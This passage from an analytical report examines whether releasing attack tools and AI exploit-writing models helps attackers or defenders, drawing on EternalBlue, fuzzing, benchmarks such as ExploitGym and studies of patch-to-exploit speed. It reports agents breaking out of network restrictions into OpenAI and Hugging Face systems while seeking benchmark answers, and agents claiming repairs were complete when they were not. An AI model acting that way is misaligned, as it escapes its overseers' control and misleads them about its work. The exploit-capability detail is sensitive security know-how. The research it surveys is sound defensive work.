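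### EternalBlue and WannaCry

An owner can also try to keep an attack tool entirely secret. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows shares files, secret for more than five years. This policy assumes that nobody else will find the flaw and that nobody will steal the exploit.

The second one failed. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the agency, which had learned of the theft. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. On 12 May the WannaCry worm used it to spread ransomware, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's National Health Service trusts. That same month Metasploit, a free tool, gained its own version of the exploit, which the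 agency had kept secret for years.

The link between release and harm is clearer for EternalBlue than for the other tools, because WannaCry contained the leaked exploit. But the attack came 59 days after the patch, and computers with the patch installed were safe from EternalBlue. At the pace of patching in Kenna's 2020 study, between a fifth and a half of vulnerable systems would still have been exposed when WannaCry arrived.

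If the agency had reported the flaw when it found it, Microsoft could have released the patch years earlier, and far fewer vulnerable machines would have been left by 2017. The delay has to be weighed against any intelligence the agency gathered with EternalBlue, which outsiders cannot assess. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry. If they were right, the leak helped a state's hackers as well as novices.

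### Fuzzing tools

Fuzzing means feeding a program unusual input until something goes wrong. In 2013 Michał Zalewski, a security researcher at Google, released a free fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop, or AFL. It records which parts of a program each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new parts, and alters those further. After millions of attempts it can expose flaws deep inside a program, even if the person running AFL has never read the program's code. AFL's release caused far less alarm than SATAN's, even though AFL finds new flaws and SATAN could only recognise known ones.

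In 2016 Google began running AFL and similar tools continuously on open-source software through OSS-Fuzz, a free service that reports its findings privately to the maintainers. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that after five months the service had covered 47 projects and found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. By August 2023 it had helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects, according to the service's own description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

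No other tool discussed here has such a well-documented benefit to defenders. But these are counts of flaws, not of break-ins prevented by fixing them, and attackers might never have found or used many of those flaws. The harm is much harder to see because a fuzzer leaves no trace in an exploit that someone writes after using it, whereas Litvak could recognise Metasploit's code inside malware. Attackers can run AFL too, and nobody knows how many zero-days they have found with it.

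There is still good reason to think defenders gained more. Suppose a week of fuzzing exposes 100 flaws in Postroom. If the vendor runs the fuzzer first and fixes them all, an attacker who runs it afterwards will find very little, but if the vendor never runs it, the attacker has 100 flaws to choose from. A free fuzzer therefore protects users of well-maintained software and endangers users of neglected software. Google paid for the computers and ran the tests itself, which let many projects benefit that might never have fuzzed their own code.

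Kilian and Ingram (2026) announced in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz would begin attaching AI-written patches to some of its reports, to reduce the work for maintainers. For now, Google engineers check each patch before sending it.

### Why the outcomes differed

These cases are famous, so they are not a fair sample of attack tools. They also differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but the amount of skill each tool replaced seems to have mattered a great deal. SATAN's users still had to break in themselves. Someone who finds a crash with the fuzzer AFL still has to turn it into a working attack, which can take an expert weeks. An exploit-writing system can do that work too, so the good experience with fuzzers is less reassuring about releasing such a system. Metasploit, Cobalt Strike and EternalBlue came with the difficult parts finished, and groups that were already highly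 skilled used all three in real attacks. The tools saved these groups time or hid their identity, so a developer who asks only whether a system would help novices will miss part of the harm.

Defenders gained most where a few of them could protect many others. When a maintainer fixes a flaw that OSS-Fuzz has found, everyone who installs the update benefits. With SATAN, each site's administrators had to run the tool and act on the results, and Farmer's survey suggests that most did not. Metasploit and Cobalt Strike have the same limitation. A tester can show a hospital that its network is weak, but the hospital has to pay for the test and repair the network, and its repairs don't protect other hospitals.

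Nobody could take back SATAN, Metasploit or EternalBlue once copies had spread. Cobalt Strike's owner, Fortra, had a legal claim to the program and help from Microsoft, a court and several police forces. But customers ran Cobalt Strike on their own computers, so pirated copies worked without Fortra's cooperation. The campaign against those copies began eleven years after the program first appeared, and by then attackers could get Sliver for free. Even if Fortra could have disabled every pirated copy overnight, attackers would have lost only the time it took to switch.

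## What can AI systems that write exploits do now?

Attack tools of earlier decades differed in how much skill they replaced, and an attack takes several kinds of skill. With Postroom, someone has to find the missing check, and someone has to turn it into an exploit that takes control of the mail server. An intruder who wants an office's payroll records then has to get from the mail server to other machines without alerting anyone. The vendor has to repair the flaw without blocking legitimate mail. An AI system can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another, and most published tests cover only one or two.

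### Finding, exploiting, intruding and repairing

Many real flaws are hard or impossible to exploit. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described tests of Mythos Preview, a model that their employer, Anthropic, was sharing only with selected organisations. The model found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, including many that an attacker could trigger from another computer. Even after several thousand scans, it had not managed to exploit any of these remotely, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did write exploits that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of the machine.

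A high score for exploit-writing doesn't show that a model can find flaws, because most such tests supply the flaw. A single exploit also often gives access to only one machine. If an intrusion takes ten steps and an agent has a 90% chance of success at each, it will complete all ten only about 35% of the time without retries. Retrying failed steps improves those odds, but each retry gives defenders another chance to notice.

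Repair is also different, because the vendor has to close every way in, while an attacker needs only one. A patch for Postroom might reject the message in the researcher's report but accept a slightly different one that does the same damage. Another patch might reject both messages but also block a tenth of customers' ordinary mail.

### From one-day studies to Mythos

*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) surveys the published evidence on AI and vulnerability research up to early November 2026. According to the survey, the first agent that could plan and carry out the whole process of proving a known flaw real appeared in April 2024, when Fang and colleagues tested agents on a benchmark of "one-day" vulnerabilities, also called n-days. On real software in 2024, however, AI models mostly performed single steps inside systems that people had designed. By October 2025, agents had found,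 confirmed and repaired real flaws without human help.

AI systems got better at writing exploits later and more suddenly than they got better at finding flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, rated as high severity. Anthropic then spent about $4,000 having the model try several hundred times to exploit the flaws it had found, and it succeeded twice.

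A month later, Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits and 29 partial successes. They didn't say how many attempts this took, so the success rate is unknown. Anthropic did give the number of attempts for later models in a September 2026 system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities and risks. In 250 attempts each, Claude Opus 5 produced 131 working exploits (52%), Mythos 5 produced 221 (88%) and Mythos 5.1 produced 245 (98%).

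In the Firefox tests, the models started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, and Mozilla had fixed the flaws in the next version. The models attacked a test program that imitates part of the browser but leaves out its sandbox, the barrier between a web page's code and the rest of the computer, so an exploit that works there would not by itself take over a Firefox user's machine. But Carlini and colleagues also reported that Mythos Preview had exploited new flaws in every major browser. In one case, they worked with the model to combine several exploits into a web page that could take over a visitor's operating system.

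Anthropic released its newest models in November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against cybersecurity misuse, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The published test scores come from Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 performs about as well on these tasks as the older Opus 4.8, because it usually hands flagged requests to that model. The scores therefore show what the model can do for approved users or for someone who defeats the safeguards.

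### What the tests count as success

CyberGym, an older benchmark, tests whether an agent can reproduce a known flaw from a description and the program's code. Two benchmarks from May 2026 require more. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and awards up to 16 points for progress from reaching the faulty code to fully controlling the V8 process. *ExploitGym* (2026) covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. To succeed, an agent has to run code that the target should forbid and use it to read a secret.

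*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on the two newer benchmarks. The CyberGym scores come from *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success here | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Description of a flaw, program code | Reproducing the flaw | 66.6% | 83.1% |
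| ExploitGym | A flaw and an input that triggers it | Running forbidden code through that flaw | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench | A vulnerable program and the patch | Running any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| Firefox 147 | Crashes found earlier | Reading and writing files that web code should not reach | 2 in several hundred tries | 181, tries not stated |

The newer model looks only moderately better than the older one on CyberGym, but it succeeded ten times as often on ExploitGym. Many early comparisons used tests on which the best models were already close to the maximum score, which Epoch AI, a research group, found made large differences in exploit-writing hard to see. Anthropic no longer reports CyberGym results for that reason.

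The newer tests also have limitations. Mythos Preview read the secret in 226 ExploitGym tasks, but in 69 of them it exploited a flaw other than the intended one. The benchmark counts those as failures, although an attacker would count them as successes. ExploitGym's standard setting also switches off some defences and allows two hours per task. In Anthropic's later runs, the model under test also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

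ExploitBench's figure of 21 of 41 counts a flaw as exploited if any of six attempts succeeded, so it is a poor measure of reliability. In a later comparison that Lbath and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview produced a complete exploit in 14% of 410 attempts on a benchmark of browser-engine flaws. The number of attempts suggests that this benchmark was ExploitBench. If so, the improvement since then is large, because Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 222 of 410 runs (54%). *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) examines another problem, which is that an agent that gives up early can score below its ability. When Anthropic prompted Mythos 5.1 to keep going, its average score rose from 11.8 to 12.6 out of 16.

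Another of Anthropic's tests measures finding and exploiting flaws together. A model gets an entry point into a fully patched open-source program and has to find a flaw and build as much of an exploit as it can. Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each made some progress in 79% to 80% of trials, and gained full control of 4, 13 and 17 programs respectively. So the models were about equally good at finding flaws and differed almost entirely in how well they could exploit them. The test had roughly 830 entry points, so even Mythos 5.1 rarely gained full control.

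Tests of whole intrusions are scarcer. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs two "cyber ranges", which simulate multi-step attacks. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its early-access programme for defenders, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. Completing a range shows that a model can chain the steps of an attack, but not that it could avoid detection on a monitored network.

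The best evidence from real networks comes from an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards used previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions. While looking for the answers to a benchmark, the agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They chose these targets themselves and worked over days to weeks. Hugging Face and the evaluation group METR confirmed what happened. The case shows that current agents can carry out a long intrusion against real defences, though one case can't give a success rate.

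### Memory and skill

ExploitGym and ExploitBench use flaws that already have patches. The advisories, the fixes and sometimes finished exploits are online, so a model may have learned them in training, or an agent may look them up. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of older Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to published explanations of how to exploit them.

Suppose a test has 100 flaws, and a model has memorised solutions to 30 of them and can solve 20% of the rest by skill. It will score 44%, but it will succeed only 20% of the time against flaws that nobody has written about. The 20% figure is a better guide to the danger from zero-days. An attacker with an n-day benefits from the model's memory, but less than the score suggests, because she could have downloaded the published exploit.

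Models can't have recalled all their exploits from training data. For one ExploitBench flaw, the known public exploits worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. Lee had privately discussed the same approach with the author of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 attacks against smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency, all reported after the models' training data ended. Only Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12, taking a total of $35 million in simulations.

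### Attack and repair on nonpublic flaws

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) built five test environments to compare attack with repair on the same flaws. The solutions were not public, which was meant to avoid the memory problem. Four environments involved flaws the researchers had investigated, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. For the fifth, they created a variant of a communication protocol.

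The tests covered seven combinations of a model and the software that lets it act, with three hours for each task. Fixed programs, not AI judges, graded the results from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A repair had to stop attacks and keep the repaired software working.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
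| B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. These differences are hard to interpret because the two tasks have different grading rules, so half marks for an attack may be easier or harder to earn than half marks for a repair. The results are easier to interpret in environments C and D0, where no system earned any credit for a repair, although some made progress with attacks.

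Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average repair score, 0.217, but Opus 5 scored 0.600 for attack and Gemini only 0.044. Gemini's scores favor defense more than Opus 5's only because Gemini is worse at attacking. A developer who reports only the difference between repair and attack scores could therefore make a weak model look protective.

Results were also mixed in two comparison groups. In one, three systems worked on 209 already public flaws. An attack in this group only had to reproduce visible signs of the flaw, so it was closer to a simple proof of concept than to a full exploit.

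| System | Successful attacks (of 209) | Successful repairs (of 209) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

The last system's lead for repair is small and could be due to chance. For one type of memory error, Opus 4.7 succeeded in all 20 attacks but only 11 repairs. In the other group, which tested weaknesses in cryptography, repair scored higher than attack in both environments. Whether AI is better at attack or repair therefore depends on the kind of flaw as well as the model.

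A separate experiment with a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, doesn't settle whether models are better at attack or repair. Over 15 matched pairs of tasks, the model averaged 0.200 on repair and 0.133 on attack, but with environment A excluded, its average was 0.167 higher on attack than on repair.

Heldt and colleagues then tested whether repairs also stopped other exploits. They examined 524 intervals during defensive work in which the first exploit had stopped working, the software had not changed between tests, and they had tried at least one other exploit. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of these intervals, or about 18%. This is not the failure rate of finished patches, because many of the intervals share origins and some capture unfinished work. In the other 82%, the software may still have been vulnerable to exploits that nobody tried.

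In another experiment, an attacking agent and a defending agent took turns, and the attacker could read each new patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code first. However, under the rules the attacker also won if the patch broke the program, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail. The result is therefore good evidence that the defender seldom produced a complete repair, but much weaker evidence that the attacker kept getting around sound patches.

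The agents also often reported that a repair was complete when it wasn't. Of the 12 nonpublic cases in which an agent reported a complete repair and the score was known, nine did not earn full marks. Telling agents where in the code to look raised repair scores in three of the five environments. Vendors know their own code, so they may get better repairs than these tests suggest, if someone checks them.

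### The quality of AI-written patches

Figures from real use are more encouraging. Lbath and colleagues report that users of OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service that finds and fixes flaws for selected partners, rolled back only 0.53% of its fixes. In another programme, maintainers merged 69% of the AI-written patches. People also write imperfect patches. In a 2017 study that the survey cites, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes had not fully removed the flaw.

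The 0.53% and the 7% measure different failures, however. People usually roll back a patch because it breaks something. A patch that leaves a second way in can stay in place for years, and Heldt and colleagues found this kind of failure by trying further exploits. The rollback figure also comes from OpenAI itself. A merge is somewhat better evidence because the maintainer has accepted the patch, but maintainers can also miss a second way in.

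Benchmark results for repairing vulnerabilities vary widely. On one set of real vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84%. On 200 other repair tasks, Compagna (2026) of the security company Endor Labs found that Claude Fable 5 passed the functional tests 59.8% of the time but the security tests only 19.0%. Anthropic later acknowledged that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked more defensive coding than its successor's did, so the low score may be partly due to blocked requests. Lbath and colleagues concluded that repair is the least measured part of the field, since few reports count how many patches hold up.

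### Cost and the human skill that remains

Carlini and colleagues report that about a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other results. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. One complex exploit for already patched Linux flaws took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In the Postroom example, reducing the development cost from $6,000 to $2,000 was enough to make an unprofitable attack profitable.

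Costs are likely to keep falling. Lbath and colleagues project the cost of a confirmed finding and of an accepted patch, assuming that both will eventually fall by a factor of 4.7 a year, a rate that Epoch AI measured for AI performance in general. If the cost of exploits fell at the same rate, a $2,000 job would cost about $90 two years later.

Some attacks now need very little human skill. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. In another test, researchers gave the model 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and, without further help, wrote successful exploits for more than half of those 40. But conditions were favourable, because the engineers worked at the company that built the model, faced no safeguards and had colleagues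 who knew how to set up the tests. People also helped make some of the most damaging browser exploits.

Vulnerability records suggest that outsiders need less expertise as well. Lbath and colleagues found that people or groups with no earlier credit received 70% of credits for vulnerabilities published in the first ten months of 2026, up from 51% in 2025. Before this rise, their share had been falling for years. AI is a plausible reason for the increase, though few records name the tool used to find the flaw. Finding a flaw also takes less expertise than exploiting it.

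Defenders still need experts to check the results. Security firms examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. They confirmed that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were serious, according to Anthropic. A maintainer who trusted the ratings would spend much of her time on flaws that were minor or not real. Attackers need less of this expertise, because they can see that an exploit works when it takes control of a machine. A patch that passes its tests may still have a hole in it, and checking for one takes skill.

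## How much time does a patch still buy?

Even a complete patch protects only the people who install it, and it also reveals where the flaw was. The vendor repairs Postroom by adding the missing check on incoming messages. Anyone with the old and new versions can compare them, see that the new one rejects a certain kind of message, and infer that the old one mishandles it. Security researchers call this "patch diffing".

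Coordinated disclosure accepts the risk that attackers will learn from a patch, because a vendor can't protect its customers without sending it to them. It works well only if most customers install the patch before attackers turn it into an exploit. The honeypot study of 2002 and 2003 found hints that attackers learn from patches. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), David Brumley and colleagues used Microsoft's patches to automatically generate exploits for five Microsoft programs. They warned that when a vendor sends a patch to some customers before others, the first to receive it could attack those still waiting.

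For most flaws, writing an exploit stayed slow and needed an expert. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note that a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious 2023 flaw, took about two weeks. They also cite a 2020 Mandiant analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Unit 42's *The State of Exploit Development*, also from 2020, examined 500 public exploits for severe flaws. On average, they appeared 37 days after the patch, although 14% appeared before it and 23% in the week after. Attackers may have had private exploits sooner.

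### How an average can be negative

Google's Mandiant publishes the best-known figures on time to exploit. According to Lbath and colleagues, Mandiant's mean time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five in 2023, and to an estimated minus seven in 2025. A few very early attacks can make the mean negative even if attackers usually strike after the patch. For example, if they first exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus seven days but the median is plus five.

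If the following year has two such zero-days and only eight ordinary flaws, the mean drops to minus 19, although nobody has become faster at turning patches into exploits. Mandiant's mean is therefore a poor guide to how long customers have to install a patch, because a zero-day pulls it down sharply even though its victims had no patch to install when the attacks began.

Attackers can also seem faster in recent years than they were, because the slowest attacks haven't happened yet. If attackers first exploit half of a year's flaws after ten days and the other half after 400, an early count will give a mean of ten days and a later one 205. AI is unlikely to explain most of the decline in Mandiant's mean, which had already dropped to five days by 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software.

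VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports a share rather than an average. Of the 884 flaws newly exploited in 2025, attackers had used 28.96% by the day the CVE record appeared, up from 23.6% in 2024. But a CVE record can come out long after the patch. Unit 42 found that exploits appeared 23 days before the record on average, so some flaws in VulnCheck's count probably already had a patch when attackers first used them.

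Lbath and colleagues used a list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record. This limit treats old and recent years alike but leaves out slow attacks. Rapid7 (2026) used the same list and reported that the median time to listing fell in 2025, whereas Lbath and colleagues found no trend.

| Source | Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
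|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Mean time from patch to first observed attack | 63 days (2018–19), 5 days (2023) | about −7 days (2025) |
| VulnCheck | Share exploited by the day of the CVE record | 23.6% (2024) | 28.96% (2025) |
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from CVE record to CISA listing | 2–5 days (2022–25) | 2–5 days (2026) |
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from CVE record to public exploit code | 1–2 days (2020–25) | 5 days (2026) |

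The 2026 figures show no clear acceleration. VulnCheck's share was flat in the first half of the year, according to Lbath and colleagues. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in those six months, slightly more than half of the 2025 total. Meanwhile, the number of CVE records more than doubled, from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026.

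Lbath and colleagues suggest two explanations. Defenders may have kept up with the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI widely or in ways that show up in these records. The CISA median was also only two days, so it had little room to fall. And CISA's list lags behind the attacks. When Pauley and colleagues compared it with their own traffic records for 44 flaws, they found that they had seen attacks before the listing in 26 cases. In half of the cases, they had seen them more than 30 days before. Part of that delay arose because CISA only started the list in November 2021, eight months into their study.

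### Whether the defence came first

The order of events matters more to a customer than the average interval between them. Pauley and colleagues used cloud servers as an internet telescope, recording whatever traffic arrived, and followed 63 flaws. Publication came before the first attack for 90% of the flaws, but a defence came before it for only 56%.

The researchers counted one supplier's detection rules as the defence and assumed users installed them immediately, so the 56% doesn't show how often a vendor's patch came first. A patch may have been available earlier than the rule, but most customers would have taken longer to install it. Non-paying users also received the rules 30 days late.

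Many of the rules came only slightly too late. The supplier often issued its rule within ten days of publication, which suggests that it learned of the flaw when everyone else did. Only eight of the 63 flaws had a rule before publication, and someone affiliated with the supplier had found five of those eight. The researchers calculated that if the rules issued within 30 days had been ready on publication day, the defence would have come before attacks for 65% of flaws. Telling the makers of detection systems about flaws early, as coordinated disclosure already does for software vendors, could therefore prevent some attacks even if nobody patched faster.

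React's maintainers disclosed the React2Shell flaw and released a patch on 3 December 2025, and attacks began within hours. A company that patched all its servers the next morning would have been unusually quick and might still have been too late. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after disclosure, and one in Marimo in less than ten. Cases like these attract attention because they are fast, so they show how quickly attackers can act but not how quickly they usually do.

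### How long installation takes

Few organisations can install a patch within hours. They often have to test it first in case it crashes their systems, and many patches require downtime, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Xiao and colleagues regard Windows Autopatch, a service that manages updates for organisations, as fairly fast, yet it typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

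By other measures, patching is much slower. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that a patch for software on employees' computers could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. They also cite a report by the telecommunications company Verizon that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Devices such as hospital equipment and industrial controllers can go unpatched even longer, because their owners can seldom switch them off.

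Automatic updates patch machines faster. In data on 8.4 million vulnerable machines, silent updates took 27 days to patch half of them, while manual updates took 41. The next table shows how much difference this makes if exploits arrive sooner, assuming the number of unpatched machines keeps halving at the same pace. It also includes a hypothetical case in which that number halves every three days.

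| Time needed to build an exploit | Manual updates | Silent updates | Half patched every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 46% | 0.1% |
| 7 days | 89% | 84% | 20% |
| 2 days | 97% | 95% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 99% | 99% | 89% |

*Share of machines still unpatched when the exploit is ready.*

Silent updates protect many machines that manual updates would leave exposed if attackers need a month to write an exploit. If attackers need only two days, the two methods leave almost the same number of machines open to the first attacks. Silent updates still reduce the harm if the attacks continue for weeks, but patching modestly faster no longer protects most users before the exploit is ready.

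### AI and the patch gap

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn patches into exploits. They used 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview received each code change and its severity rating but had no internet access. It caused the intended crash for 14 of the 18 flaws, usually within 40 minutes, and produced working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. As in Anthropic's earlier Firefox tests, the exploits did not have to get past the browser's sandbox.

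They also tested 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code Microsoft doesn't publish. The model again produced eight working exploits, at an average cost of about $2,000. Each gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, so an attacker would first need some access to it. Microsoft had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely, but Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 13 of them. An organisation that postpones patches with low ratings may therefore be taking a larger risk than it thinks.

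These times somewhat overstate the model's speed. The researchers reported the fastest of three attempts and had already picked out the security patches, which an attacker might have to do herself. Most attackers also had no access to Mythos Preview.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's later experiments with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. The researchers took advantage of Mozilla's practice of publishing fixes in Firefox's source code before shipping them to users. For the Firefox patches in Anthropic's test, the median wait was 19 days, during which users had no update to install.

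The researchers gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox, some basic tools and only the information that was public when that version came out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which changes concerned security. The researchers told it to look for unreleased fixes, then gave it no further help. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file on a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

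GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12 hours. Computing cost about $1,000 per version. The researchers had framed the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards, including Z.ai's, stopped them.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that GLM 5.3 can exploit every Firefox patch, because the model could choose among all the unreleased fixes and needed only one successful attack per version. The six successes also weren't fully independent. Against the most recent versions, the model needed a second, unpublished flaw, and KIberblick reports that it found the same one in every attempt. The $1,000 also leaves out most of the cost of the research. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic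 test environment. An attacker would also need a test environment, though probably a cheaper one.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed, so the failure is only weak evidence that Chrome is safer. They recommend that developers keep fixes private until they can ship them, and avoid publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM 5.3 needed less than two days. Keeping fixes private would close the gap before the release but wouldn't help afterward, because attackers can compare the finished programs from before and after the update, as Mythos Preview did with Windows.

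### Whether withholding an exploit still helps

Many attackers do not wait for public exploit code. Pauley and colleagues found that only 39% of the flaws they studied had public exploit code before the first attack. VulnCheck (2026) reports that about a third of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. In more than half of the ransomware cases, defenders first learned of the flaw because attackers were already using it as a zero-day. Withholding an exploit after the patch could not have prevented those first attacks.

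However, 95% of the attack traffic that Pauley and colleagues recorded came after an exploit was public. Some of that traffic would have come that late anyway, since attacks on a flaw can continue for years. But the two figures fit a common pattern in which a few capable attackers move first and many others wait for code to copy. Withholding an exploit mainly delays this second group.

AI makes that group smaller, because more people can afford to have their own exploit written. In the Postroom example, attackers who pay $1,000 for an exploit can profit until 78% of customers have patched, compared with 98% if the code is free. About three quarters of Postroom's customers had patched by the end of June, so the attack would remain profitable for more than eleven weeks after the patch even if nobody published an exploit. A researcher who holds back code for the usual 30 days would stop only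 people who lack the money or the skill to use a model. If prices fell as fast as Lbath and colleagues assume, then a year later the exploit would cost about $210 and the attack would be profitable until 94% of customers had patched, so publishing the code would add very little.

This applies only when a model can exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview failed to produce working exploits for ten of the 18 Firefox patches and 13 of the 21 Windows patches. For those flaws, a published exploit would have given attackers something they couldn't get from the patch with one of the best models available at the time. Newer models are much better, so the number of such flaws is probably falling. Silvanovich's view that an extra 30 days of secrecy no longer protects anyone is convincing for flaws that a model can exploit in an afternoon, but less so for the difficult ones. To check which kind she has found,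 a researcher could give the patch to a widely available model and see how far it gets.

### Defences that do not depend on fast patching

The best evidence is for preventing flaws. Memory-safe programming languages rule out many of the errors that let attackers take control of a program. As Android's developers adopted them, the share of Android's vulnerabilities involving such errors fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Lbath and colleagues consider memory-safe languages the only strongly supported measure of the 15 they assessed. But they help mostly with new code, and rewriting a large existing program is still very hard.

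Vendors can also remove code that attackers could reach. One company used AI to cut a fifth of the code in OpenSSH, a remote-login program, that strangers can reach before logging in. Vendors can also divide a program into compartments, so that an attacker who breaks into one can't get at the rest. Chrome began to keep different websites in separate processes, and reports of one kind of flaw that lets a site read another's data fell from nine to two in six months, though these numbers are small. If Postroom's message reader had no access to stored mail, the missing check would matter much less.

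Detection rules can reach customers faster than patches, but attackers adapt to them. In the days after Log4Shell was disclosed, Pauley and colleagues saw attackers move to variants that the first rules missed. For machines that can't get updates, government guidance recommends isolating them from the rest of the network. That is sensible advice, although nobody seems to have measured how well it works.

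Lbath and colleagues found no study that had tested any of these defences against an AI attacker. Epoch AI's experiment comes closest to such a test. In one attempt, GLM 5.3 could read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections kept it from the file until it added several more stages to the attack. On 27 October, Mozilla fixed the unpublished flaw that the most recent attacks had relied on. That should make future attacks of this kind harder, whichever newly patched flaw an attacker starts from.

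## Would attackers have had the capability anyway?

If no attacker had ever found the missing check in Postroom, the researcher who did could have told nobody without harming customers, and publishing would only have helped attackers exploit a flaw they didn't know about. If a criminal had found it a month later, her silence would have left every office exposed with no patch on the way. The developer of an exploit-writing system faces the same uncertainty. If attackers will soon get an equally good model elsewhere, withholding this one mostly hurts defenders. Otherwise, releasing it gives attackers a capability they would have lacked.

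### Rescorla's doubts about finding flaws

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (presented in 2004, journal version 2005), Rescorla asked whether finding flaws in order to fix them does any measurable good.

When a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw first, most attackers learn of it on the day of the patch and break into machines that nobody has updated. Let B be the cost of those break-ins. When an attacker finds it first, he and his associates exploit it privately, at a cost of A, until someone notices. Then the vendor releases a patch and the public phase follows as before. Let p be the chance that someone else finds the flaw if the researcher keeps quiet. Rescorla assumed that this person would always be an attacker, which favours disclosure. Even so, disclosing the flaw reduces the expected cost of break-ins only if

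p(A + B) > B

If private exploitation of Postroom would cost $300,000 and the public phase $700,000, p has to exceed 70%. The threshold is high because disclosure guarantees the public phase, which silence might avoid.

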